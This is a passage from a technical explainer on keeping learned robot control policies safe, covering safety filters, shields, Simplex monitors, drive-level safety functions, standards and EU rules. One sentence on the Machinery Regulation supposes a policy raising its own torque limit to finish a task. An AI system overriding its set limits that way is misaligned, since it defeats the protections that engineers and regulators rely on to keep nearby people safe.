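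q̇ ≤ α(q_max − q)

The second step treats this as a speed limit with its own barrier function, h₂ = α(q_max − q) − q̇, and requires ḣ₂ ≥ −βh₂. Written out, that is

q̈ ≤ −(α + β)q̇ + αβ(q_max − q)

Muraccioli and colleagues set α + β = λ and αβ = λ²/4ζ², which gives

q̈ ≤ −λq̇ + (λ²/4ζ²)(q_max − q)

The right-hand side describes a damped spring that draws the joint toward its limit. With ζ = 1 the spring is critically damped, so the joint approaches the limit as fast as it can without overshooting. A larger ζ slows the approach. The team uses the same construction to keep parts of the robot's body from colliding, replacing q_max − q with the distance between the two parts.

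The rule's simplicity reduces the joint's usable range. The joint in the Simplex example, moving at 4 rad/s with a braking rate of 40 rad/s², needs 0.2 rad to stop. With λ = 20 and ζ = 1, both α and β are 10, and the first step requires the joint to be at least 0.4 rad from its limit at this speed. The filter starts to slow the joint earlier, at 0.8 rad. However, the rule never requires braking harder than αq̇, which is 40 rad/s² here, just within the motor's ability.

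A curved barrier function, h = √(2b(q_max − q)) − q̇, where b is the braking rate, follows the true stopping distance and recovers the lost range. But the joint must then brake at the full rate b whenever it reaches the edge of the safe set, which leaves no margin if the motor is weaker than expected.

### Torque limits and the quadratic program

These rules restrict acceleration, but the filter has to output torque. The robot's equation of motion connects the two:

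τ = M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + g(q) − τ_ext

M is the inertia matrix, the C term covers forces from the joints' own motion, g is the torque due to gravity, and τ_ext is the torque from contact with the ground or other objects. At any instant the robot has measured q and q̇, so τ depends linearly on q̈. A torque limit, τ_min ≤ τ ≤ τ_max, is therefore a linear limit on acceleration, and the filter can handle it together with the speed and position rules. On a humanoid, the equation also includes the six coordinates that describe the body's position and orientation. No motor acts on these directly, so the filter sets their torques to zero.

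At every control cycle, the filter solves a quadratic program. This is an optimisation problem that minimises a sum of squares subject to linear constraints:

minimise ‖τ − τ_policy‖² subject to all the limits

If the policy's command satisfies every limit, the filter passes it through unchanged. Otherwise, the solver finds the nearest command that does. These problems have no false minima where a solver could get stuck, and solvers are fast. Morton and colleagues ran their filters with over 300 constraints at 1,000 Hz or more on a desktop computer.

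The joint turning at 4.5 rad/s shows how the limits combine. Suppose its limb has an inertia of 1 kg·m² and gravity pulls it in the direction of motion with 20 Nm, so that τ = q̈ − 20. If the motor can produce up to 60 Nm in either direction, the acceleration must lie between −40 and 80 rad/s². The policy commands 10 Nm, which would accelerate the joint at 30 rad/s². The speed rule allows only 10 rad/s², so the filter reverses the torque to −10 Nm, which still lets the joint speed up at the allowed rate.

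Clipping would have let the original command through, because 10 Nm is far inside the motor's limits, and the joint would have passed 5 rad/s about 17 milliseconds later. A tighter clip would not have helped either, because gravity would still have accelerated the joint at 20 rad/s² with the torque clipped to zero. Clipping limits torque without accounting for the joint's position or speed. In the simulated walking tests of Muraccioli and colleagues, clipping the torque did not change how often the policy exceeded its joint limits.

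The filter's placement also matters. Many humanoid policies follow a reference motion, such as a recording of a person, and a filter can correct either that reference or the torque that results from the policy's output. Morton and colleagues compared the two in simulation with a robot making a chopping motion toward a table. With one policy and no filter, the hand was in the forbidden zone in 20.6% of frames. Correcting only the reference still left the hand there in 12.6% of frames, because the policy overshot the safe motion it was following. Correcting only the torque reduced this to 0.28%, and correcting both reduced it to 0.05%.

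### What counts as the nearest command

Muraccioli and colleagues tested two ways to measure how far a corrected command is from the original. TorqueTask minimises the difference in torque, ‖τ − τ_policy‖². FDTask (for "forward dynamics") minimises the difference in the acceleration that the torque should produce, ‖M⁻¹(τ − τ_policy)‖².

The results can differ considerably because joints affect one another. Consider a leg swinging freely, with an inertia of 2 kg·m² at the hip, 0.25 kg·m² at the knee and a coupling term of 0.5 kg·m² between them. The policy's command would accelerate the knee by 8 rad/s² more than a limit allows. Both measures remove that excess, but they adjust the leg differently:

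| What the filter minimises | Change in hip torque | Change in knee torque | Change in hip acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque deviation | +0.24 Nm | −0.94 Nm | +2.1 rad/s² |
| Acceleration deviation | −4 Nm | −2 Nm | none |

Slowing the knee disturbs the hip. A filter that minimises torque deviation leaves most of this disturbance uncorrected, while a filter that minimises acceleration deviation applies 4 Nm at the hip to cancel it. This correction preserves the rest of the motion exactly if the inertia matrix is right, but disturbs the hip if the matrix is wrong. Muraccioli and colleagues identify this dependence on the model as the weakness of FDTask, and TorqueTask did better on their H1, whose official model has the wrong mass.

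Neither measure accounts for a standing robot's balance, which a small change at the ankle can upset more than a large change at the elbow. Morton and colleagues therefore give the most weight to the forces between the feet and the ground, less to the motion of the hands, any raised foot and the centre of mass, and the least to posture. They also include ground contact in the filter's model. When they left it out and applied a plain filter to the reference for an extreme forward lean, the corrected motion kept the robot's centre of mass over its original footprint but lifted its feet off the floor.

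A filter enforces only the limits that engineers write into it. The H1's filter covers joint position, speed, torque and self-collision, so the robot can stay within all of these limits and still fall over.

### Looking further ahead

A barrier function evaluates a command by its immediate effect, which can lead a robot into a dead end. Morton and colleagues give the example of a humanoid walking under a bar at head height. It can avoid the bar by crouching forward or bending backward. Both keep the head clear at first, but bending backward soon makes the robot unstable. In their tests a human operator could choose between them, while an autonomous robot would need another layer of planning.

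Before allowing a command, a predictive filter checks that the robot could still follow some feasible path to safety afterwards. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety for learned models of the world, describes a version that plans with a margin for disturbances. Its guarantee holds with high probability, as long as the disturbances stay within known bounds. The Black-Box Simplex Architecture of Mehmood and colleagues applies the same principle with stored plans, but its monitor accepts or rejects the policy's command as a whole, while a predictive filter can search for a nearby command that keeps a path to safety available. To do this, the filter must solve a much larger optimisation problem at every step, one that includes the robot's nonlinear dynamics.

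Reachability-based filters do most of this work in advance. The method that Lin and colleagues use starts from a function l(x) that measures the distance to the nearest failure, such as a collision. It then calculates a value for every state:

V(x) = the smallest l along the robot's path, if the controller makes the best possible choices and disturbances are as bad as possible

If V is zero or less, the robot may already be unable to avoid failure. While V is positive, the filter doesn't change the policy's command. When V reaches zero, a quadratic program finds the command closest to the policy's that keeps V from falling further. For the joint that needs 0.2 rad to stop, V reaches zero exactly 0.2 rad from the limit, so the policy can use the range that the linear barrier rule would have blocked.

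Computing V is difficult because the work grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Lin and colleagues reduce the Go1 to a simple model of its movement across the floor and treat the difference between model and robot as a disturbance. The robot estimates the bounds of this disturbance as it walks. A neural network trained on precomputed solutions then estimates V from a laser scan of the surroundings. The filter can therefore handle unfamiliar places, but its guarantee is only as good as the network's estimate. It also corrects walking commands (forward speed and turning rate) instead of joint torques, so the policy that moves the legs still has unrestricted control of the motors.

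### Shields built from temporal logic

Some safety rules concern the order and timing of events, which a limit on speed or distance cannot express directly. *Shield Synthesis* (2015) gives the example of a traffic-light controller at a crossing between a highway and a farm road. Both lights must be red whenever an emergency vehicle approaches. If the controller outputs anything else, a small added component called the shield corrects it. Engineers write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "within five steps".

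Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain how a computer can build a shield from the rules and a model of the surroundings. The model has a finite number of states, and the calculation treats the situation as a game in which the environment always makes the worst possible move. It proceeds as follows:

1. Mark every state that breaks a rule as unsafe.
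2. Mark a state as dangerous if, whatever the robot does, the environment can force it into an unsafe or dangerous state.
3. Repeat the second step until it marks no new states.

The remaining states form the winning region, and the shield permits every action that is certain to keep the robot there. In one example, a delivery drone flies between buildings in wind that can blow it off course. A cell beside a building is dangerous if both of the drone's useful moves, north and east, could make it hit the wall.

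A shield can give the policy a list of permitted actions to choose from (a pre-shield) or replace an unsafe action after the policy chooses it (a post-shield). *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) points out that both come from the same calculation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) proves that such shields enforce their rules, interfere as little as possible and always leave at least one action available.

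An absolute shield is often too strict because it forbids any action that could conceivably go wrong. A probabilistic shield instead permits an action if the risk stays within a set limit, but the total risk over several actions can still exceed that limit. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with a 10% limit on the chance of failure over four steps. At each step, a bold action fails 10% of the time and a cautious one never fails. The shield permits the bold action at every step because the policy could choose the cautious action from then on. A policy that chooses the bold action all four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

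Shields of this type can handle models with billions of states, but joint control requires far more. If a robot has 29 joints and the model divides each joint's position and speed into only ten levels, it has 10^58 states. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes a more basic obstacle. No general procedure can compute the shield that permits every safe action for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden changes, as walking robots do. Designers therefore use more restrictive methods, such as barrier functions, for the joints. Temporal-logic shields are better suited to decisions with few options, such as whether to enter a room.

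### When switching and correcting amount to the same thing

*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025), from Graz University of Technology, connects these shields to Simplex. Its monitor applies the usual next-state check, but when it rejects a command, it sends the fallback controller's command for that cycle only, then checks a new command from the advanced controller in the next cycle.

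This also describes a post-shield that uses the fallback's command as its replacement. Switching and correcting are therefore the same when the monitor makes a new decision every cycle and takes every replacement from the fallback. They are also the same when there are so few possible commands that the nearest safe one is the fallback's, as with a brake that is either on or off.

A safety filter and a Simplex switch differ when the monitor leaves the fallback in control for longer, or when some safe command is closer to the policy's own than the fallback's is. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) contrasts a method that changes an unsafe action slightly with its own design, in which the fallback takes over. On the Furuta pendulum, for example, the neural network regained control only after the fallback had brought the pendulum close to rest. A filter would have let the network keep operating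 near the edge of the safe set.

A safety filter and a Simplex system can also differ in how much of the safe range they allow. A filter can use any command the motors can produce, but a Simplex system has to stay where its fallback can recover. Maderbacher and colleagues give a small example with one variable that must stay between −3 and 8. With the original fallback, they could verify a region that reached only as high as 4. When their software added short sequences of commands to the fallback, the region extended to 8, which shows that the original fallback had caused the lower limit.

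A small correction is worth making only if the original command has some value. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the F-16 went into a dive. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, the aircraft's automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground. There was no reason to stay close to the pilot's input. Similarly, if a learned policy has stopped producing sensible output, it is better to switch completely to a fallback.

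### When no command satisfies every limit

The most serious objection to filters is that the quadratic program may be infeasible, meaning that no command satisfies all of its constraints at once. The basic theory of barrier functions assumes that the controller can apply as much force as it needs, and Morton and colleagues acknowledge that adding motor limits to the program removes the theory's guarantee.

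The filter's constraints can become infeasible for the joint in the torque example while the joint is still safe. Suppose the joint has a higher speed limit and is moving at 6 rad/s, 0.65 rad from the end of its range. With λ = 20 and ζ = 1, the position rule requires an acceleration of −120 + 65 = −55 rad/s² or lower. The motor, working against gravity, can brake at only 40 rad/s², so no command satisfies both the rule and the motor's limit, even though the joint needs just 0.45 rad to stop. Engineers could avoid the conflict by reducing α to 6.7 per second, so that the rule never requires braking harder than 40 rad/s² at this speed. The joint would then have to stay at least 0.9 rad from the end of its range while moving at 6 rad/s.

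For one joint, this check takes a line of arithmetic. For a whole humanoid it is much harder, because the joints share constraints on collisions and balance, and satisfying one can mean breaking another. Sometimes no command satisfies them all. Morton and colleagues describe a humanoid standing still while an obstacle moves toward it. If the filter's model assumes both feet stay in place, a collision eventually becomes unavoidable, because the only safe response is to take a step.

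Designers have several ways to handle an infeasible program, and each gives up something:

- **Relaxing the limits.** Morton and colleagues add a slack variable, t, which allows a constraint to be broken by an amount t at a high cost in the objective. The program then always has a solution, but the limits are no longer guaranteed.
- **Ranking the limits.** Muraccioli and colleagues suggest, as future work, putting position and collision limits ahead of those on speed and torque. This helps only if the torque limit is lower than what the motor can physically produce.
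- **Leaving the filter.** Muraccioli and colleagues tested two versions of this. One applies a torque that opposes each joint's motion, and the other returns to the policy's own command with its torque clipped. Liu and colleagues keep the robot's arm where it is.

Opposing the motion or holding the arm still amounts to switching to a simple fallback, so these systems combine a filter with something like Simplex. Neither fallback is proven to keep the robot safe. Holding still is reasonable for an arm on a securely standing robot, but it may not stop a robot that is losing its balance from falling. Some researchers instead train a filter to choose the least harmful action when no safe one exists.

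Chattering, in which the command flips rapidly back and forth at the edge of the safe set, is easier to manage. The theory assumes that the filter acts continuously, but a real one runs every T seconds. If the policy always pushes as hard as the speed rule allows, each cycle multiplies the remaining gap to the limit by 1 − λT. At 50 Hz with λ = 20, this factor is 0.6 and the joint approaches its limit smoothly. At the same rate with λ = 75, the factor is −0.5, so a joint that is 0.5 rad/s below the limit is 0.25 rad/s above it one cycle later, then 0.125 rad/s below it. Running the λ = 75 filter at 1,000 Hz raises the factor to 0.925 and removes the oscillation. Morton and colleagues likewise report that sampling has a negligible effect at about 1,000 Hz but can cause visible violations or chattering at about 50 Hz.

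Reducing λ also prevents chattering, but it increases the overshoot from model errors, δ/λ. It is therefore better to run the filter faster than the policy, as Muraccioli and colleagues do. Their filter runs at 1,000 Hz with a 100 Hz policy on the Kinova arm, and at 400 Hz with a 40 Hz policy on the H1. They could not run it faster on the H1 because more frequent commands caused delays in the robot's software interface.

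Simplex systems can also chatter. In a simulation by Maderbacher and colleagues, the monitor switched rapidly between the fallback and a controller that kept issuing commands to fill two nearly full water tanks. A lower threshold for returning control prevents this but worsens task performance. A well-tuned barrier filter avoids the problem by tightening its limit gradually, so the command has already changed by the time the robot reaches the edge of the safe region.

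## Putting the limits in the motor drives

Simplex monitors and safety filters both depend on a model of the robot and usually run as software on a computer that also does other work. Functional-safety engineers, who design protective functions to have few dangerous faults, prefer to put the limit after that software, in the motor drive. Makers of collaborative robots, which work beside people without a fence, also prefer this. A drive that cuts the power when a joint turns faster than 2 rad/s needs only the joint's speed and that limit, with no model of the robot or the policy.

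Every torque command must also pass through the drive to reach the motor. Nidec's *Machine safety functions in variable speed drives* (2017) describes the drive as well suited to be the final link in the safety chain. As long as nobody can rewrite the drive's limit from the main computer, it stays the same even if engineers retrain the policy, the computer crashes, or an attacker takes the computer over. The limiting function is also simple enough to analyse part by part. The relevant international standard, IEC's *Adjustable speed electrical power drive systems* (2016), lists possible faults for components as small as resistors and connectors, but no comparable list exists for the weights of a neural network.

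### Cutting torque, limiting speed, limiting torque

The most basic function is safe torque off (STO). A typical robot motor keeps turning only while transistors in the drive switch current between its windings in the right order. STO blocks the switching signals. A transistor that fails stuck on might jerk the rotor through part of a turn, but it could not keep the rotor spinning without the switching sequence.

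STO removes torque without braking the joint. ABB's *Typical safety functions* describes the motor as coasting to a stop, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* adds that STO is meant to prevent an unintended start, not to stop a moving motor. Other functions slow the joint first or limit its motion during normal work:

| Function | What the drive does | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Safe torque off (STO) | Removes the power that produces torque | The joint coasts, or falls under gravity |
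| Safe stop 1 (SS1) | Slows the joint under supervision, then applies STO | The joint falls once the power is off |
| Safe stop 2 (SS2) | Slows the joint, then monitors its standstill with the power on | The joint presses hard on anything that pushes against it |
| Safely-limited speed (SLS) | Monitors the speed and reacts if it passes a limit | A stationary joint pushes with full torque |
| Safely-limited torque (SLT) | Keeps the torque below a limit | The joint builds up speed |

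Unlike a barrier filter, a speed limit in the drive usually triggers a stop once the measured speed passes the limit. Some drives also have a version that only raises an alarm. Pilz's *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2* distinguishes safe motion functions from safe monitoring functions, which report that a limit has been exceeded but don't trigger a reaction. An engineer who relies on a monitoring function must therefore ensure that something else stops the robot.

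Torque is harder to limit precisely, because many drives measure current and estimate torque from it. Kim and colleagues allowed for 10% uncertainty in the motor constant on their biped. With that much error, a nominal cap of 150 Nm could let through 165 Nm. Friction in the gears adds further error.

The IEC standard doesn't cover whether the commands that reach the drive are valid. That suits a learned policy, since the drive's certificate doesn't depend on the policy being right, but the drive will carry out any harmful command that stays within the limits. The standard also doesn't cover cybersecurity or the risk analysis of the finished machine. The robot's designer has to decide which safety functions each joint needs and what limits to set.

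### What a performance level measures

ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions at five performance levels, from PL a to PL e, by how often they might fail dangerously without anyone noticing in time. A dangerous failure is one that stops the protection from working, whether or not anyone is hurt. PL d allows between one dangerous failure in ten million hours and one in a million hours. PL e is ten times stricter.

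The standard also sorts designs into categories by their structure. In category 3, no single fault may disable the function, which in practice usually means two channels that check each other. Undetected faults can still accumulate until the function fails, and category 4 also guards against this.

The level depends on the sensors as well as the drive. The drive maker B&R rates STO on one of its product lines at PL e, category 4. Standstill monitoring reaches PL d with one type of position encoder and up to PL e with another. STO needs no measurement because it only cuts the power, but a limit on speed or position can't be more dependable than the sensor it uses.

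Robots with many joints need many such functions. Suppose each of a humanoid's 29 joints has its own speed limit, built to the worst failure rate that PL d permits. On each robot, one of those limits would fail about every 34,000 hours. A fleet of 500 robots, each working 4,000 hours a year, would have 58 such failures a year. An injury would also require the policy to drive the affected joint too fast before anyone noticed the fault, so the injury rate should be much lower. That rate still depends on the policy if its errors are frequent, or if the same event causes both the policy's error and the limit's failure.

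Collaborative arms from the Danish company Universal Robots, for example, have configurable limits on joint position and speed, on speed and force at the tool, and on the arm's momentum and power. The company's *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* lists every safety function as PL d with a category 3 architecture. It also warns that hazards may remain if the user's settings differ from those identified as necessary in the risk assessment. PL d describes how reliably the arm enforces its configured limits, so someone still has to choose the right ones.

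### The 2025 robot standard

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including tools and workspace. The previous edition required performance level (PL) d and category 3 for all safety-related control functions. According to the safety consultancy IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition largely drops this rule and assigns levels to individual functions. Part 2 lists these levels in an informative annex, which is guidance rather than a requirement. The component maker IDEC notes that Part 1 has a binding annex on performance.

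The new Part 1 also requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in the 2011 edition, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, which reports that every robot manufacturer has gaps to close.

The new edition divides robots into Class I and Class II by the manipulator's mass, maximum force and maximum speed, and matches the required protection to the risk of each class. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) lists a test for measuring the maximum force of a Class I robot among the main changes. This matters for learned policies because the measured maximum holds whatever software is running, provided the test makes the robot exert the most force its hardware can produce.

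According to The Robot Report, the new edition incorporates material on contact with people from ISO/TS 15066, a specification published in 2016. That specification set limits for each region of the body. For the chest, it allows 140 N when the robot presses on a trapped person and 280 N for a brief impact. These limits apply where the robot touches the person, but the drive controls only the joint.

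### From joint torque to contact force

The force a joint can exert depends on the distance from its axis:

F = τ / r

With a torque cap of 150 Nm, the limb can press with 300 N at a point 0.5 m from the joint. At 0.1 m, where a hand might be caught in the crook of an elbow or knee, it can press with 1,500 N. To keep the force there to no more than 140 N, the cap would have to be 14 Nm. The GR-3's knee can produce 366 Nm, about 26 times as much.

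Even 14 Nm is not safe on its own, because a torque cap doesn't bound the energy of a moving arm. The motor adds energy for as long as it pushes in the direction of motion:

E = τθ

where θ is the angle, in radians, through which the joint turns. Take a limb with an inertia of 1 kg·m², starting at rest, and ignore gravity and friction. After one radian at 14 Nm it has 14 joules and is turning at 5.3 rad/s, so a point half a metre from the joint is moving at 2.6 m/s. At 150 Nm it would have 150 joules.

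Suppose the limb then hits the chest of someone standing against a wall. If the chest acts like a spring with stiffness k = 25 N/mm, the peak force is √(2kE), which for 14 joules is about 840 N, three times the impact limit of 280 N. To stay within that limit, the limb can carry only about 1.6 joules, which it reaches at 1.8 rad/s.

A speed limit solves this only if the drive reacts in time. If the limit is 1.5 rad/s and the drive takes 10 milliseconds to detect the excess and remove the torque, a joint pushing with 150 Nm gains another 1.5 rad/s in that time, reaches 3 rad/s and carries 4.5 joules. With the torque also capped at 14 Nm, the joint gains only 0.14 rad/s and carries about 1.3 joules, which is within the energy limit.

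DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, reaches a similar conclusion. For robots that protect people by limiting power and force, it normally calls for safe monitoring of torque or force, speed, and position. Speed monitoring is needed partly because the robot takes time to stop. Position monitoring keeps the robot in areas where the contact limits can be met. The robot's shape also matters, whatever the drive settings, because the same force does more damage through a sharp edge than through a broad pad.

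### Motors too weak to injure

A designer can avoid much of this by choosing motors and gears that cannot produce dangerous forces. This protection has no threshold to set and no electronics to fail, and software can't override it.

A joint's maximum torque depends on the gear ratio as much as on the motor. A motor that produces 1.5 Nm gives 150 Nm through a 100:1 gearbox, before losses, and 15 Nm through a 10:1 gearbox. The gearbox also multiplies the effective inertia of the spinning rotor by the square of the ratio. A rotor of 0.0001 kg·m² adds 1 kg·m² to the joint at 100:1 but only 0.01 kg·m² at 10:1, so the arm is easier to push away. However, a lower ratio also lets the joint move faster. If the motor can spin at 300 rad/s, the joint's top speed is 3 rad/s at 100:1 and 30 rad/s at 10:1, so a lightly geared arm may still need a speed limit.

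Weak robots can do useful work. Mitsubishi Electric suggests Class I robots for sorting light parts, visual inspection, teaching, and packing cosmetics, but concludes that their limited strength and speed make them unsuitable for many processes in car manufacturing, metalworking and furniture making.

Legs are harder to limit. If a 100 kg biped stands on one bent leg with its weight acting 0.15 m behind the knee, the knee needs about 150 Nm just to hold still. A robot of that size therefore needs knees strong enough to hurt someone. Its arms could be weak, and Sárosi notes that recent research on physical safety emphasises compliant mechanisms, which give way on contact. Neither would protect a person if the whole robot fell on them.

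### Limits that tighten when someone is near

A fixed torque limit has to be low enough to be safe in the most dangerous situation the robot will meet. For a joint that could trap a hand, the calculation above gave 14 Nm. A robot needs brief peaks far above that to jump, catch itself after a shove or lift a heavy box, even if it spends most of its time well below. A fixed limit would therefore remove the peaks that make a learned policy valuable.

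In collaborative systems, the robot can carry two or more certified sets of limits, and a sensor that detects people can select between them. The policy can use nearly all the torque when nobody is nearby, but the drives enforce the lower limits when a person enters the monitored area.

The monitored area has to be large, because people move while the system reacts. Suppose detecting a person, switching limits and slowing the joints takes half a second in total. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 m in that time, and a robot walking toward them at 1 m/s covers another 0.5 m. The area must therefore extend at least 1.3 m beyond the robot's reach. A robot in a family kitchen would need the lower limits most of the time, while one in a fenced-off part of a warehouse would rarely need them.

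The arrangement also makes the safety case depend partly on the sensor. A certified laser scanner can detect something entering an area but may not distinguish a person from a trolley. A camera with a neural network can make that distinction, but then a learned component again determines how much force the robot may use.

An arm holding a load will drop it when the power is cut, unless a brake engages. If the brake closes within 50 milliseconds, the load falls about a centimetre, which is usually acceptable, and the IEC standard includes a safe brake control function. SS2 instead keeps the power on while the drive checks that the arm stays still. A biped has no equally simple option, because locking its joints does not keep it balanced.

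### European law from January 2027

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It exempts machines built for temporary use in research laboratories, which would cover many experimental robots but not robots sold for factory work.

Its design principles favour the approach in this section. Manufacturers must first eliminate or minimise hazards through inherently safe design, then add protective measures for the remaining risks, and only then rely on warnings and instructions. They must set the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including during the machine's learning phase. A policy that could raise its own torque limit to finish a task would break this rule if the higher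 limit were dangerous.

The regulation puts safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" in its strictest category, which requires assessment by an independent body. Embedded systems with such behaviour are included only if they ensure safety functions. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep safety functions separate from the learned policy. The policy that moves the joints should fall outside the category if conventional drive functions keep people safe, but inside it if the manufacturer relies on the policy to respect the limits. Either way, a control system with self-evolving behaviour must not move the machine beyond its defined task and movement space.

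The regulation does not define "self-evolving", and whether the term covers a network that stopped learning before it left the factory is open to dispute. The certification company Intertek (2025) argues that it does, because behaviour that evolved in training appears during operation, and expects most machine-learning components to need the stricter treatment. The regulation's wording gives some support to the opposite reading, because it calls for manufacturers to assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour over its lifecycle, which suggests change after sale. Intertek's opinion does not bind a court, but a manufacturer that plans for the stricter treatment is less likely to be found non-compliant.

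The rules changed again in July 2026. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, takes the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery out of the EU's general AI Act, and the European Commission must write them into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the German standards commission KAN, describes the change as long contentious. Manufacturers therefore know the basic safety requirements for 2027 but not yet the detailed ones for AI.

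The EU recognised the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 as a harmonised standard on 7 September 2026, according to IBF Solutions, but under the old directive, which expires within months.

### Safety systems for humanoids

Humanoid makers plan to sell robots for shared workplaces before a safety standard for them is complete. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) cites a projection of more than 50,000 humanoid shipments in 2026 and reports that international safety standards for these machines are still in development. Koetsier expects humanoids to start working without fences within 18 months (*Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, 2026).

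The Italian company Generative Bionics combines AI with independent safety-critical control systems in its Gene.01 humanoid, so it keeps the separation that functional-safety engineers recommend. A sensor skin across the robot's body measures force, pressure, proximity and temperature. These measurements could give a safety controller information that a drive lacks, since a drive can measure a joint's torque but not where a person is touching the limb. The company plans its first trials in a working shipyard in early 2027 and a commercial launch between 2028 and 2030.

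Chip makers also want to supply this market. In June 2026, *Nvidia targets robot safety as humanoids edge toward factory floors* (Wang, 2026) reported that Nvidia was targeting robot safety. A safety-rated computer could run a monitor or filter more dependably, but its certificate would not cover the drives or the finished robot.

Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, whom Koetsier quotes, argues that a robot that has to rely on collision avoidance has already gone wrong earlier, and that trust should come from a company's record of learning from every failure. Daniele Pucci, the head of Generative Bionics, contrasts a machine that is clever on average with one that is safe in the worst case. Learning from failures can make errors rarer, so the drive's protection is needed less often. But a company can learn from a new situation only after a robot has met it, while a drive limit applies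 the first time.

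## Giving the policy full access and training it to respect limits

A torque cap low enough to protect someone's hand could prevent a humanoid from catching itself after a trip. Some researchers therefore give the policy the motors' full torque range and train it to use that range safely. They argue that any fixed layer between the policy and the joint restricts what the robot can learn as well as what it can do.

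### The case for torque commands

A position interface requires choosing the gains Kp and Kd. To test how much this choice matters, Kim and colleagues trained walking policies for their biped, TOCABI, in simulation with 16 combinations of stiffness and exploration noise, the random variation that training adds to a policy's outputs. At the stiffness of the robot's conventional controller, the policy never learned to walk. At half that stiffness, it learned only when the noise was low. A quarter or an eighth of the conventional stiffness worked for walking and squatting but not for running, which needed half. The gains for TOCABI also made the simulation unstable on Atlas, a humanoid of similar weight. A torque policy learned all three tasks on TOCABI with one set of settings, which also worked for walking on Atlas.

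Policies that command torque still need tuning. Chen and colleagues had to add rewards for body orientation and for hip and thigh posture that their position policy did not need. In *SATA*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) describe that method as highly sensitive to its training settings. But engineers can do this tuning in simulation, where a bad choice cannot break a robot, whereas Chen and colleagues note that PD gains need tuning on the hardware.

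Torque commands can also make a robot compliant, meaning its limbs give way when pushed. If a person's hand blocks the robot's knee and the policy moves its target further to get past the hand, a PD controller increases the torque. A torque policy that commands 10 Nm pushes with 10 Nm until its next output, whether or not the knee moves. Li and colleagues give the example of a stuck leg, which a position policy may try to force into place with enough torque to damage the robot or endanger people nearby.

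Torque control does not guarantee this compliance. A torque policy also reads the joint angles, so it can learn to resist a push as stiffly as a PD controller. TOCABI's 100:1 gears make its legs hard to push aside even when the commanded torque is low. Whether torque policies are safer overall depends partly on which position policy researchers compare them with.

The full motor range matters most in emergencies. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz trained a policy for the Unitree B1, a large quadruped, with random shoves that set its speed to as much as 0.5 m/s along each horizontal axis. They then tested it in simulation with shoves of up to 5 m/s, or 100 times the kinetic energy. They report that the robot could resist these shoves and recover from them, but do not give a success rate. A torque cap based on ordinary walking might have prevented these recoveries.

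### Torque policies since 2022

Before 2022, researchers had demonstrated torque policies for legged robots only in simulation. Chen and colleagues were the first to put one on a real quadruped. Their Unitree A1 crossed a sloping lawn, loose pebbles and an air mattress, and withstood kicks from several directions. It briefly got stuck in the pebbles until the operator commanded a higher speed. The team had worried that a torque policy would transfer poorly from simulation to hardware, but found the transfer no harder than with a position policy.

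A heavier robot lands harder and does more damage if it falls. In 2023 the 100 kg TOCABI became the first human-sized biped to walk with a torque policy. The policy controlled the 12 leg joints, while PD controllers held the upper body in a fixed pose. An untrained torque policy outputs almost no torque, so the robot must learn to support its own weight before it can learn to walk. Kim and colleagues shortened this stage by first training the network on 200,000 examples to reproduce the torques that counteract gravity. This pre-training took less than ten minutes, and the policy then learned about as fast as a position policy, or faster.

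Li and colleagues added a simple model of a muscle between the network and the motors of a Unitree Go2, a small quadruped. The model remains in place when the real robot is operating:

τ = τ_limit · α · (1 − sign(α) · q̇ / q̇_limit)

α is a smoothed version of the network's output, between −1 and 1, τ_limit is 23.5 Nm on the real robot, and q̇_limit is the joint's maximum speed. With α = 1, a joint at rest receives 23.5 Nm. At half its maximum speed it receives 11.75 Nm, and at full speed it receives none, so the policy cannot drive the joint any faster. If the joint is moving the other way at half speed, the formula gives 35.25 Nm. The policy can therefore brake a moving joint harder than it can accelerate it, as long as the motor can supply the torque. The weaker acceleration at speed would also let a Simplex monitor use a smaller margin.

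The team also raised τ_limit gradually during training, starting from 7.05 Nm, in imitation of a growing animal. After 2,500 of about 3,000 rounds, the limit had reached about 19 Nm, roughly 70% of the way to the full 23.5 Nm. The team then used the full limit on the real robot, which gave the policy about a quarter more torque than it had late in training. The policy still worked on the robot, but training results are a weaker guide to a policy's behaviour when its authority changes afterwards.

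The Go2 succeeded in all five trials of each of four hardware tests: a sideways push, a soft mattress, a low tunnel and a downward stomp. With only five trials, the true failure rate in each test could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. The robot also walked 1.2 km over varied ground while the operator only steered. It sometimes fell on a wet surface, but it did not thrash its legs. Because it was compliant, it could not keep its body at the right height with a 5 kg load, and its lower legs touched the ground. It learned only a walking gait.

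Dowdy and Chagas Vaz chose the B1 because large quadrupeds can carry equipment over difficult ground. In simulation, their robot reached 3.5 m/s and used stairs without a camera, but they have yet to test it on hardware. TOCABI is therefore still the heaviest of these four robots to have walked with a torque policy outside simulation.

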